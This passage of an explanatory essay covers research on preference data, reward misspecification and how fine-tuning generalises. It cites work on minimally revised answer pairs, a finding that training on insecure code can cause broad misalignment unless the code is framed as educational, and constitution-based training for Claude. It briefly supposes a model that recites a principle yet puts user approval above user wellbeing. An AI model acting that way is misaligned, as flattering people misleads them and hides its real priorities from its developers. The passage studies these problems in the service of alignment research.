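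D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made preference data more specific by having a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improve answers from Llama 3 8B while changing them as little as possible. They treated the revision as the preferred answer. The two versions shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 18% for existing pairs from UltraFeedback. The researchers also changed the training objective, because a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good. If a model's answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, learning to imitate a preferred answer that deserves 8 could make it worse. Their objective lets the developer specify whether training should make preferred answers more or less likely.

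With both changes and 32,000 pairs, Llama's score on a difficult benchmark rose by 7.65%, closing 45% of its gap with GPT-4-turbo. This shows that clearer comparisons can improve ordinary performance, but the researchers did not test how the model extrapolated. The instructions asked the reviser for clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the pairs don't show which of these matters. If GPT-4-turbo consistently mistakes engaging answers for better ones, every model trained on its revisions will tend to learn the same mistake.

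Context in the training data can also affect which rule a model learns. Training on insecure code framed as educational didn't cause broad misalignment, plausibly because the educational purpose accounted for the bad code, so the examples no longer favoured a general rule of harming users. Copying a good model's internal representation can change how fine-tuning generalises, but this requires already having a good model.

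Developers can also state the intended rule, as Anthropic does in the written "constitution" it uses to train its Claude models. A principle such as "put the user's wellbeing before their approval" covers cases that no rater has seen, and it can contradict an error that all the raters share. Its effect depends on whether training makes the model act on it, because a model could learn to recite the principle and still put approval first. Developers can check this on familiar cases where wellbeing and approval conflict. In less familiar cases, there may be several ways to extrapolate "wellbeing" that all fit the training data.
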